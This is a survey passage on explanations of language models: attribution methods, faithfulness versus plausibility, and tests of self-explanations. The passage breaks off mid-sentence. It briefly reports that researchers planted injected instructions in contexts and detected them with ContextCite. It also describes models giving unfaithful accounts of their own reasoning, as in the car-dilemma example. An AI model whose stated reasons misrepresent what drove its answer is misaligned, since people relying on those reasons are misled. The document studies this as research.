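# Explanations of generative language models: how they are made, whether they are faithful, and whether people understand them

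## What counts as an explanation of a language model's answer, and how is it judged?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them for medical and legal questions as well as for help with code and prose. An explanation of a model's answer is an account of why the model gave that answer rather than another. The field that makes and tests these explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability. According to Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, its aims include exposing errors and biased behaviour and giving people a basis for deciding whether to rely on a model's output. Sun also cautions that every explanation is a simplified and possibly imprecise approximation of what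 happens inside the model.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from older work on classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a few fixed categories, such as spam and not spam. This vocabulary fits language models imperfectly because of how they produce text.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them using weights that training has set. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After the words "This patient probably has heart", the token "disease" might get a probability of 0.93 and "failure" 0.04. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text, until it draws a marker that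 ends the answer. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product of single steps:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Explaining a classifier's output means accounting for a single choice among a few labels. A language model's 300-token answer comes from 300 predictions, each of which depends on the tokens already generated, so "why did the model write that?" is too vague to answer. It could mean why the answer was yes, why it mentioned cholesterol, or why it ran to three paragraphs. Researchers usually narrow the question to a short final answer, which makes the problem similar to explaining a classifier's output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with two possible answers in its experiments and describes free text as an open problem for its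 method.

Because a model's answers are drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs, and the explanations can differ too (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). This limits how well any explanation can help someone predict the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues ran two openly available models many times on the same questions and calculated how accurate an ideal observer would be if they always knew the model's most likely answer. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, this observer could close 77.8% of the gap between an ordinary observer's accuracy without explanations and perfect accuracy. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figure was 91.0%. The rest of the gap is due to chance, so no account of the model's reasons could close it.

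Unlike a spam filter, a language model can be asked for its reasons, and it will give them immediately and fluently. It generates those reasons token by token, just as it generates the answer, and it has learned from human writing what reasons usually sound like. The request is also part of the prompt, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that asking a model to explain its decision may influence the decision.

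### One patient, six explanations

An invented case illustrates the different kinds of explanation. A prompt describes a 58-year-old man who gets chest pain when he exercises. His electrocardiogram shows a flat ST segment, a part of the trace that doctors check for signs of poor blood supply to the heart. His cholesterol and blood pressure are normal. Asked whether he has heart disease, the model answers yes. When someone changes only his age, to 45, the model answers no. If repeated runs give the same two answers, age made the difference for this patient. Mayne and colleagues open their paper with a similar pair of patients to make the point that a faithful explanation should mention the influence of age.

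An *input attribution* gives each part of the prompt a score for how much it contributed to the answer. In this example, the scores might be +0.41 for chest pain on exercise, +0.33 for age, +0.15 for flat ST segment and −0.12 for normal cholesterol. The minus sign means that the detail counted towards "no". In Sun's notation, an input attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each input token. Interfaces often show the scores by colouring the words, which is why input attributions are also called "heat maps" or "highlight explanations".

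A *self-explanation* is an account that the model writes of its own answer, such as "His chest pain on exertion and the flat ST segment suggest narrowed coronary arteries." If the model writes its answer ŷ before the explanation z, it draws z from p(z | x, ŷ), and the written explanation cannot have influenced the answer. If it writes the explanation first, it draws the answer from p(ŷ | x, z), and the explanation could have influenced it. Sun distinguishes these two arrangements and a third, in which one model learns to produce the answer and explanation together.

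The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model generates before its final answer, for example, "Pain on exertion fits angina. Normal cholesterol speaks against it. At 58 the balance tips towards disease." Researchers introduced it mainly to improve answers, and its use as an explanation came second. Many products show a shortened version, called a *reasoning summary*, instead of the trace.

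A *description of activations* puts part of a model's internal state into words. An activation is the list of numbers that represents this state at one layer and one position in the text. A description might be that the pattern active at the word "exercise" accompanies mentions of reduced blood flow to the heart in other texts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods that use a second language model to write such descriptions for components of the first, down to single neurons.

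With a *knowledge graph*, a store of facts in which named relations join pairs of entities, the explanation is a chain of linked facts called a reasoning path. For example, a path might consist of these facts: the patient has exertional chest pain, exertional chest pain is a symptom of coronary artery disease, and coronary artery disease is a heart disease. A reader can look up every medical link in the path, but that doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on it.

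Finally, a *narrative explanation* is connected prose, usually written by a language model from technical data such as the scores above: "The chest pain this man gets when he exercises weighed most. His age pointed the same way, and his normal cholesterol pulled slightly in the other direction." This is easier to follow than a column of numbers, but the rewriting can add or drop information. Saying that the chest pain "weighed most" is a fair reading of its +0.41 score, but adding "because his arteries are narrowed" would be an invention.

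Textbook classifications of interpretability methods do not cover every kind of explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides interpretability into behavioural methods, which compare inputs with outputs without looking inside the model; attributional methods, which score parts of the input; concept-based methods, which look for human concepts in the model's internal states; and mechanistic methods, which try to recover the algorithm the model runs. Self-explanations and reasoning traces do not fit naturally into any of these categories, because they are themselves behaviour of the model and need explaining as much as the answer does.

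### Convincing, or true of the model

Any of these six accounts can convince a reader without being correct about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers still rely on this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they argue, this may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

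The self-explanation in the heart-disease case is plausible because it is medically sound, but unfaithful because it leaves out the age that flipped the answer. Mayne and colleagues found a real example in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The prompt described a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle. They collected only one answer per question, so a single reversal could be due to random sampling. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

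At the other extreme, an explanation could list every calculation the model performed. The list would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could read it, because a model with 27 billion weights does about 50 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Less extreme cases are common. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation can describe the decision process correctly and still be too technical for the people who have to act on it.

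A faithful explanation can also look bad because the model's reasoning is bad. Suppose the model had answered yes only because the patient's record mentioned a cardiology ward. An explanation that named the ward would seem absurd to a doctor, but it would be the most useful one available because it would show that the answer did not depend on the patient's condition. If researchers tune an explanation method until doctors like its output, the method may stop revealing such flaws.

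Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment, because people cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's computation. Anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Tests therefore have to be indirect, and each rests on assumptions about what a faithful explanation would entail. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it must leave something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

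Plausibility is also complicated, because it depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson even though a doctor may recognise it as flawed. A plausibility score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the people who gave it.

### Whether the reader has understood

An explanation can be faithful and plausible without helping its reader understand the model. *Perceived understanding* is how well people say they understand a model or its output, for example by rating the statement "I understand why the model gave this answer" from 1 to 7. *Objective understanding* is how well they do on a test of that understanding, in which the experimenter might describe another patient and ask what the model will answer.

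Rating scales are much easier to use, and researchers use them far more often. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies that tested explanations on users, mostly people with medical training. Of these, 33 assessed understanding. Self-report alone was the most common method, in 17 studies, while only two used questionnaires to find out how users thought the model worked. The reviewers find this surprising, given that people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. They also distinguish understanding the explanation from understanding the model. In one study, most of the medical experts found the charts easy to interpret and could tell which factors had mattered more, but they still did not understand the model. Only four of the 82 studies dealt with text, and the search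 for papers ended in May 2024, so the counts mainly reflect older research on other kinds of data. Users probably overestimate their understanding at least as much when the explanation is a chatbot's fluent prose.

### With experts, with lay people, or with nobody

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

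- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts experts to work on the real task. Cardiologists would diagnose patients with the model's help, some with explanations and some without, and the researcher would compare their diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest explanations written by people as a further baseline.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's answer for a patient.
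- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes some stand-in for quality, for example how few factors an explanation mentions.

Both the cost and the strength of the evidence about usefulness fall steeply from the top of this list to the bottom. Doshi-Velez and Kim think a stand-in is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks something people need. For example, brevity can count as a merit only after someone has shown that readers do better with short explanations.

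The order does not hold for faithfulness. One can test faithfulness by deleting the mention of chest pain from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. This test requires no participants, and a panel of cardiologists could not replace it. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not contradict Jacovi and Goldberg here, because they ask whether an explanation serves people, while Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether it is true of the model.

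### Three things to ask of a person

Experiments with people use different tasks to evaluate explanations. Participants may rate an explanation or choose between two. They may predict what the model will answer, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, or work out how the input would have to change for the model to answer differently, which is called counterfactual simulation. They may also try to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, as a doctor using a chatbot must.

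Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, formally distinguish predicting a model's answers from spotting its errors. They write f for the rule that gives the correct answer to every input and g for the rule that the model follows. A person who predicts the model well has a good grasp of g, but that is not enough to spot errors, which also requires knowing where g differs from f.

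Their example is an alien who knows no human language and watches a program sort articles by topic. The explanations highlight the word "basketball" whenever the program answers "sports". The alien soon learns to predict the program's answers, but it can't tell whether "sports" is correct, because "basketball" is just a string of bits to it. Most people reading about an ST segment are in a similar position. They may learn that the model answers yes for men over 50 with chest pain, and predict its answers almost perfectly, but still have no way to tell when it is wrong about a patient.

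Chen and colleagues prove that once a person can see the model's answer, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot help them spot errors unless they have some knowledge of the task. The proof concerns classifiers and assumes that the model's answer is the best it can give. That assumption is doubtful for language models, which may answer the same question differently on the next run and may contradict their own reasoning trace. Even so, a reader needs to know arithmetic to catch an arithmetic error in a trace.

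An explanation can also pass the error-spotting test without showing anything about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve. Yet every map would be false, because the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the answer. The maps would not help anyone predict what the model would do with a changed input.

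Ratings are the weakest guide of the three. A reader may give the self-explanation about narrowed arteries the top rating and then wrongly predict that the model will also answer yes for the man of 45. The same reader might rate a short rule, such as "yes if over 50 with chest pain on exercise, otherwise no", poorly for style and tone, yet use it to predict the model's answers for both patients correctly.

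## Which parts of the prompt led to the answer?

The heat map for the heart-disease case gave "chest pain on exercise" a score of +0.41. One way to calculate such a score is to delete those words, run the model on the shortened prompt and measure how much the answer changes. Researchers call such a deliberate change a *perturbation*. This method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can work even when the model's weights are secret. Other methods use the model's internals, such as gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the numbers that represent each token change slightly.

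The scored parts can be words, sentences or whole documents. Many chatbots search the web or a company's files before answering and paste what they find into the prompt. This pasted material is called the *context*, and scoring its parts is *context attribution*. Researchers also alter knowledge graphs, deleting facts instead of sentences.

### Turning a text answer into a number

To explain a classifier's answer, researchers measure changes in the probability of the chosen class. A language model's answer is text, so they need a different measure.

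If the software can read the model's probabilities, it can calculate how probable the original response is after the changed prompt, without having the model write a new one. This probability is again the product of one probability per token, so it can be very small. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00000000000002. Software therefore usually takes the logarithm of the product, the *log probability*, which is a more manageable number.

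Many commercial models return only text, without log probabilities. For these, the software can get an answer to the changed prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared several similarity measures. In its summarisation tests, the best substitute for the log probability was BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by meaning.

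The two approaches can disagree. If deleting a sentence in the prompt changes the response from "Heart disease is likely" to "He probably has heart disease", the original wording has become less probable but the meaning is the same. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that re-scoring the original response and generating a new one answer different questions, and that researchers should state which they are asking.

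### Sharing the credit between two sentences

Suppose the context consists of two sentences, A and B, and the probability of the original response is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

The simplest method, *leave-one-out*, deletes one sentence at a time. Deleting A lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, so A scores 0.7. Deleting B lowers it to 0.5, so B scores 0.4. The scores add up to 1.1, although the two sentences together raise the probability by only 0.8. This happens because part of the rise requires both sentences, and leave-one-out counts that part in both scores.

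The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing winnings among the players of a cooperative game, avoids this double counting. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty context one by one, in every possible order. A sentence's Shapley value is the average change when it arrives. For n sentences, with v(S) for the probability of the response when only the sentences in the set S are present, the value of sentence i is

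φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of sentences in S. With two sentences, there are two orders, and each counts for half:

φ_A = ½ (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.55

φ_B = ½ (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25

These add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

Now suppose that A and B state the same fact, so that the probability is 0.1 with neither sentence and 0.9 with either or both. Deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives both sentences zero. A reader of those scores would conclude that the context was irrelevant. The Shapley value of each sentence is ½ (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4. If five sentences stated the fact, each would get 0.16, so even a low Shapley value may only mean that other sentences in the prompt state the same fact.

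The drawback is that an exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible subset of sentences, which means 4 outputs for two sentences, 1,024 for ten and over a billion for thirty. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a family of methods that apply Shapley values to the inputs of predictive models, mostly through approximations. One common approximation averages each input's effect over a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added. Another, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to the outputs after random deletions, weighting them so that the linear model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. With ten sentences, a version of the context that keeps one sentence gets 70 times the weight of a version that keeps five.

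### Captum: choosing the parts and their replacements

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's open-source library Captum applies leave-one-out, sampled Shapley values, Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods to language models. By default, Captum explains the log probability of a response. Users decide what counts as a part of the prompt and what replaces each part.

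In one example, the prompt says that Dave is a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the response lists golf, hiking and cooking as his interests. Deleting "Palm" would leave a city that doesn't exist, so the user can replace the whole name with "Seattle". The user can also group the city with the state, since changing only the city would put Seattle in Florida. The city scored +1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking. The name "Dave" scored +0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, which could reflect a gender stereotype. Each score is relative to the replacement, so a different replacement could change it. Miglani and colleagues give examples but do not test how faithful the scores are.

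### MExGen: from sentences down to phrases

A news article may contain a thousand words, and scoring each one separately would take many model calls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method, MExGen, starts with large units and splits only the important ones:

1. The software divides the input into sentences.
2. It perturbs a few sentences at a time, runs the model and turns each output into a number, using either the log probability or a similarity measure.
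3. It calculates a score for each sentence. The best-performing variant, C-LIME, makes about ten perturbed versions per unit, changes at most three units at once and fits a linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the scores.
4. It splits the highest-scoring sentences, at most three in the summarisation tests, into phrases and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the mixture of sentences and phrases.

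For a 20-sentence article, the first round takes about 200 calls. If the top three sentences split into five phrases each, the second round has 32 units and takes another 320 calls. LIME, the older method from which C-LIME derives, makes thousands of perturbed versions by default, even for a short text.

To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how far the output score fell. They reported the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when a method finds more influential text. On short news summaries by DistilBart, a small summarisation model, C-LIME scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, scored 10.7. The gap was smaller with Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion weights (21.3 against 20.0), and on question answering with a third model (61.2 against 59.4).

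Leave-one-out, with roughly a tenth as many model calls as C-LIME, scored 14.1, 18.4 and 59.9 on the same three tests. C-LIME's extra calls therefore improved the results little for two of the models, but leave-one-out did worse than PartitionSHAP on Flan-UL2. All three models are old and weak by 2026 standards.

### ContextCite: random deletions and a sparse model

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, start from the observation that a statement in a response usually depends on only a few sentences of the context. Their method flips a virtual coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it, and does this 32 times to make 32 shortened contexts. For each one, it calculates the probability p of the original response, or of a single statement that the user has selected. It then converts p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1,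 while the predictions of a linear model can. Finally, it fits the model

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if the context includes sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

In the first two-sentence example above, if each of the four versions appears equally often and there is no penalty, A gets a weight of 2.89 and B gets 1.50. A ranks above B, as it does with Shapley values, but these weights are in log-odds.

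Sparsity reduces the computation required, because the number of shortened contexts needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 shortened contexts were enough to find which two of 98 sentences led to a response about Antarctica. The explanation still takes about 32 times as much computation as the response, although the model calls can run in parallel and be reused to explain any other statement in the same response.

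The main test is to make new random deletions, predict their effects by adding up the scores, and compare the predicted ranking with the real one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports that ContextCite reached 0.87 to 0.97 on three datasets with Meta's Llama 3 8B and 0.77 to 0.90 with Qwen3-32B. In a smaller test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it also worked with Llama 3 70B. Individual words were harder to score than sentences, perhaps because a statement depends on many words, which also depend on one another.

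The scores can help find instructions that attackers sometimes hide in web pages for chatbots to follow. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in contexts. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. With the smaller model Phi-3-mini, it did so in 85% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of attack. It sometimes missed instructions that changed the response only slightly.

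In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use earlier results to choose each new deletion instead of choosing at random. They report that this reduces model calls by up to 30%, with scores at least as good as those of existing methods.

### Joint effects and single tokens

*XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looks for words that matter together. Its example is a request for a story about a doctor and his patient. The model can infer either "doctor" or "patient" from the other, so leave-one-out gives both words low scores and may rank "his" first. The paper's method, since renamed JoPA, searches for the set of k tokens whose joint deletion makes the original response least probable. It uses gradients to pick a starting set, then repeatedly swaps one token in the set for one outside it, keeping the swap if the probability falls.

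Deleting the three tokens JoPA chose from news prompts left Llama 2 7B's original response with 60% of its probability, compared with 91% for Captum's leave-one-out and 94% for random deletion. The advantage was smaller on general instructions (55% against 60% for Captum). JoPA should do well on this test because it searches for tokens whose deletion causes the drop in probability that the test measures. It took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum took 20 to 30 minutes. But JoPA requires access to gradients, and it returns a set of tokens without showing how much each one contributed.

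*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens without deleting anything from the prompt. To explain the year "1990" in a response, for example, the software finds places in the context where the text resembles what comes before "1990" in the response. It counts the token that follows each of these places as a vote for the next token. Each context token's Shapley value is its contribution to making "1990" win the vote. These values can be calculated exactly with little compute, but they explain the vote, which is only a stand-in for the language model.

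The table compares the costs, with a context of 98 sentences as the example.

| Method | Model calls for n parts | For 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n | 98 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Sampled Shapley values (Captum) | about n per sampled order | 98 per order |
| MExGen with C-LIME | about 10n per round | 980 in the first round |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the tests | 32 |
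| JoPA | one gradient calculation, then one call per swap | set by the user |
| TokenShapley | no deletions | none |

### Causing an answer and supporting it

The passages that cause a model's answer can differ from the passages that support it. Suppose a medical record says "The patient's brother had a heart attack", and the model writes that the patient had one. The sentence about the brother caused the error but doesn't support the statement. Now suppose a guideline in the prompt says that chest pain on exertion suggests heart disease. If the model had already learned this in training and would have given the same answer without the guideline, the guideline supports the answer but didn't cause it. Researchers call finding causes *contributive* attribution and finding support *corroborative* attribution.

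A chatbot generates its references the same way as the rest of its text. Developers train or prompt models to cite passages that support what they write, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that evaluations of citations also check for this support. A model could therefore answer from memory, cite a passage that agrees and pass the check. The citation would help a reader verify the answer but would not be evidence that the model had used the passage.

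TokenShapley did well when tested on finding where a reader could check a fact, but poorly when tested on finding what changed the model's output. Xiao and colleagues mostly compared its scores with passages that people had marked as the source of an answer, which is a test of support. On one such dataset, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama 3 8B, against 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal states. But when Trinh and colleagues tested how well it predicted the effects of deletions, its rank correlations with Qwen3-32B were only 0.11 to 0.46, far below ContextCite's.

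Checking whether the text that influenced an answer also supports it can help to catch errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced an answer, then asked the model whether those sentences alone supported it. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking the same question with the whole context.

### Where deletion goes wrong

ContextCite handles repeated facts better than leave-one-out, but its linear model doesn't fit them. In the example of two sentences that state the same fact, the best linear fit predicts a probability of 0.25 with neither sentence and 0.75 with one, while the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With five such sentences, only about one in 32 random contexts would lack all of them, so a run of 32 might never show that the fact matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few contexts out of the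 fit and checking whether the linear model predicts their results well.

Parts of a response can depend on the model's own earlier words as well as on the prompt. If a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first. Deleting the birth date from the context may then barely change the second sentence's score, because the first sentence is still in place. Nguyen used a gradient method to measure this dependence in short answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. Nguyen warns against concluding from such figures that the prompt did not matter, since it may have shaped those earlier tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes tracing influence from the prompt through each generated token to the final answer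 and adding up the paths.

Deleting part of a prompt can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, the "he" in "He sometimes visits San Francisco" refers to Charlie, but if the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much this matters by keeping the highest-scoring fifth of the words in a text and either deleting the others or replacing them with words from other texts. They then checked how often the chosen words preserved the model's prediction better than random words did. For one small Llama 3.2 model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen words did better 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, so the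 same scores looked faithful on one test and worse than random on the other. Switching tests changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method did worse than random words.

These experiments covered attention and gradient scores on classification tasks, so the figures do not apply directly to ContextCite or MExGen. The same problem probably affects both methods, because they also remove or replace text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps with suitable words and saw no measurable benefit over leaving them empty, so natural replacements may not solve the problem.

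A test can be unfair even if it deletes tokens by the same procedure for every method. In some tests, a token's score determines its chance of staying in the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, and may look more faithful for that reason alone. It proposes a correction that makes every method keep the same expected amount of information.

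A model may ignore the context and answer from what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this makes perturbation an unreliable test of faithfulness for language models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the resulting low scores legitimate, because if deleting a sentence changes nothing, the model did not need it.

Trinh and colleagues tested how a model's stored knowledge affects attribution scores. They built 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from documents they would train the model on and three from documents they would leave out. They scored the passages before and after the training, using ContextCite, TokenShapley and two leave-one-out methods, AttriBoT and TracLLM. The agreement between the before and after rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages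 the model had already learned, but the best result was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%.

Trinh and colleagues regard the shift in rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has already learned its content. That is reasonable if the aim is to credit useful information, but if the aim is to find what made a difference to this model, the scores should change when it learns the material. The near-chance result is less open to interpretation, since a user can't tell from a low score whether the passage was irrelevant or its content had already been learned. A low score could also mean that another passage contained the same information. Before the extra training, the passage that ContextCite ranked first for Qwen3-32B alone recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context, yet deleting it from the full context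 lost only 7% of that gain.

### Do readers understand the scores?

A natural test of objective understanding for a heat map is to show people the scores and ask what the model will answer if a certain sentence is removed from the prompt. The user studies of scores on generated text described here mostly ask people for their opinions instead.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine-learning practitioners coloured news articles with their summaries and asked which colouring better explained how the model had produced the summary. Between 55% and 60% chose the colouring that used scores based on BERTScore, and about 35% chose the one that used log probability. The deletion tests had not predicted this preference. C-LIME had beaten PartitionSHAP in those tests, but participants showed no significant preference between the two. The researchers say that the study measured perception and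 not necessarily fidelity.

Two other studies also relied on ratings. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users choose which pieces of text to score together. Participants said it improved their understanding of the model, and in 64% of comparisons they rated explanations people had made with it as the most helpful. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports a survey in which practitioners saw generated code and code summaries with the inputs highlighted, and were asked how much the highlighting helped them understand the output. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) examined whether highlighted sources and reference numbers affected users' trust and made answers easier to check.

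## Are a model's stated reasons its real reasons?

A user can ask a model for its reasons instead of deleting parts of the prompt and rerunning the model. In the heart-disease case, the model's reply was medically sound but left out the patient's age, which was the deciding factor. Researchers can't detect this omission from the reply's wording, so they have to change the input and see how the model answers.

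Researchers have two main automatic ways to test whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons. They can ask the model for an edit to the input that would change its answer and then try the edit, or they can check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They also plant hints in prompts and check whether the model reports using them, mostly to test reasoning traces.

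### Edits that should flip the answer

"If he were 45, I would have said no" is a *counterfactual self-explanation*: the model explains its answer by describing an input that would have led to a different one. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested such explanations in three steps:

1. The model classifies a text, for example by judging a film review to be negative.
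2. The same model edits the text as little as possible so that it would get the opposite label.
3. The model classifies the edited text.

The explanation passes if the label changes, and the *flip rate* is the proportion of explanations that pass. In the paper's example, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and the label changes from negative to positive.

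The researchers tested four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion weights, and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 72 billion. Besides film reviews, they used e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used two measures of how small the edits were. Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other) to the length of the longer text. Semantic similarity compares the texts' meanings, using lists of numbers that a separate model calculates from them. The researchers also measured what share of the edits fell within passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

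Larger models flipped their own answers far more often, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between size and flip rate. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, it was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. Larger models also placed more of their edits in the passages that people had marked (correlation 0.78). Size correlated much less with closeness (0.32) and semantic similarity (0.16).

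However, a changed label is weak evidence that a model can identify the reasons for its original label. The edited review above praises the film throughout, so any competent classifier would call it positive. The new label does not show whether "dull" mattered more than "predictable", or whether changing either word alone would have changed the label. Larger models may have done better mainly because they write more convincing positive reviews.

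In one variant, the researchers asked the models to list the decisive words first and then edit only those. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, this raised the share of edits in passages that people had marked as reasons from 40% to 46%, but the flip rate, which measures how often the edits changed the model's answer, rose only from 62% to 63%.

### How small an edit would have been enough?

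To judge whether an edit is larger than necessary, one has to know the smallest edit that would have worked. This is impractical with free text, because there are too many possible edits to try. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used small tables instead. Their heart-disease table described patients only by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and contained all 1,936 combinations of the allowed values. The researchers ran seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, on every row, so they knew exactly which changes would flip each model's answer and which of those was the smallest. They did the same for income and house prices.

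When the prompt only asked for a counterfactual, o3's edits changed its own answer every time. But on heart disease, the edits went further than the nearest patient who would have changed the answer, and the excess was half the distance between the two most different patients in the table. When asked what would push a house above $1.5 million, o3 named the biggest house possible in 46% of cases, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms, floors and floor space. Such an answer is correct, but it tells the reader almost nothing about how big a house must be before o3 puts it above $1.5 million.

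When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually made edits too small to flip the answer. On the income table, the average share of edits that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest sufficient edit in more than 32% of cases on any table. Neither more capable models nor models that reasoned before answering did clearly better.

The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model to find out why. In these traces, the model calculated distances correctly but did not try to work out what it would answer itself. It reasoned as if the question were about some other classifier. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

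### Predicting the next answer

Users rarely need the exact point at which an answer flips. They may be satisfied if the reasons give them a better idea of what the model will do next. The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, which has the same first author but a mostly different team, tests for this:

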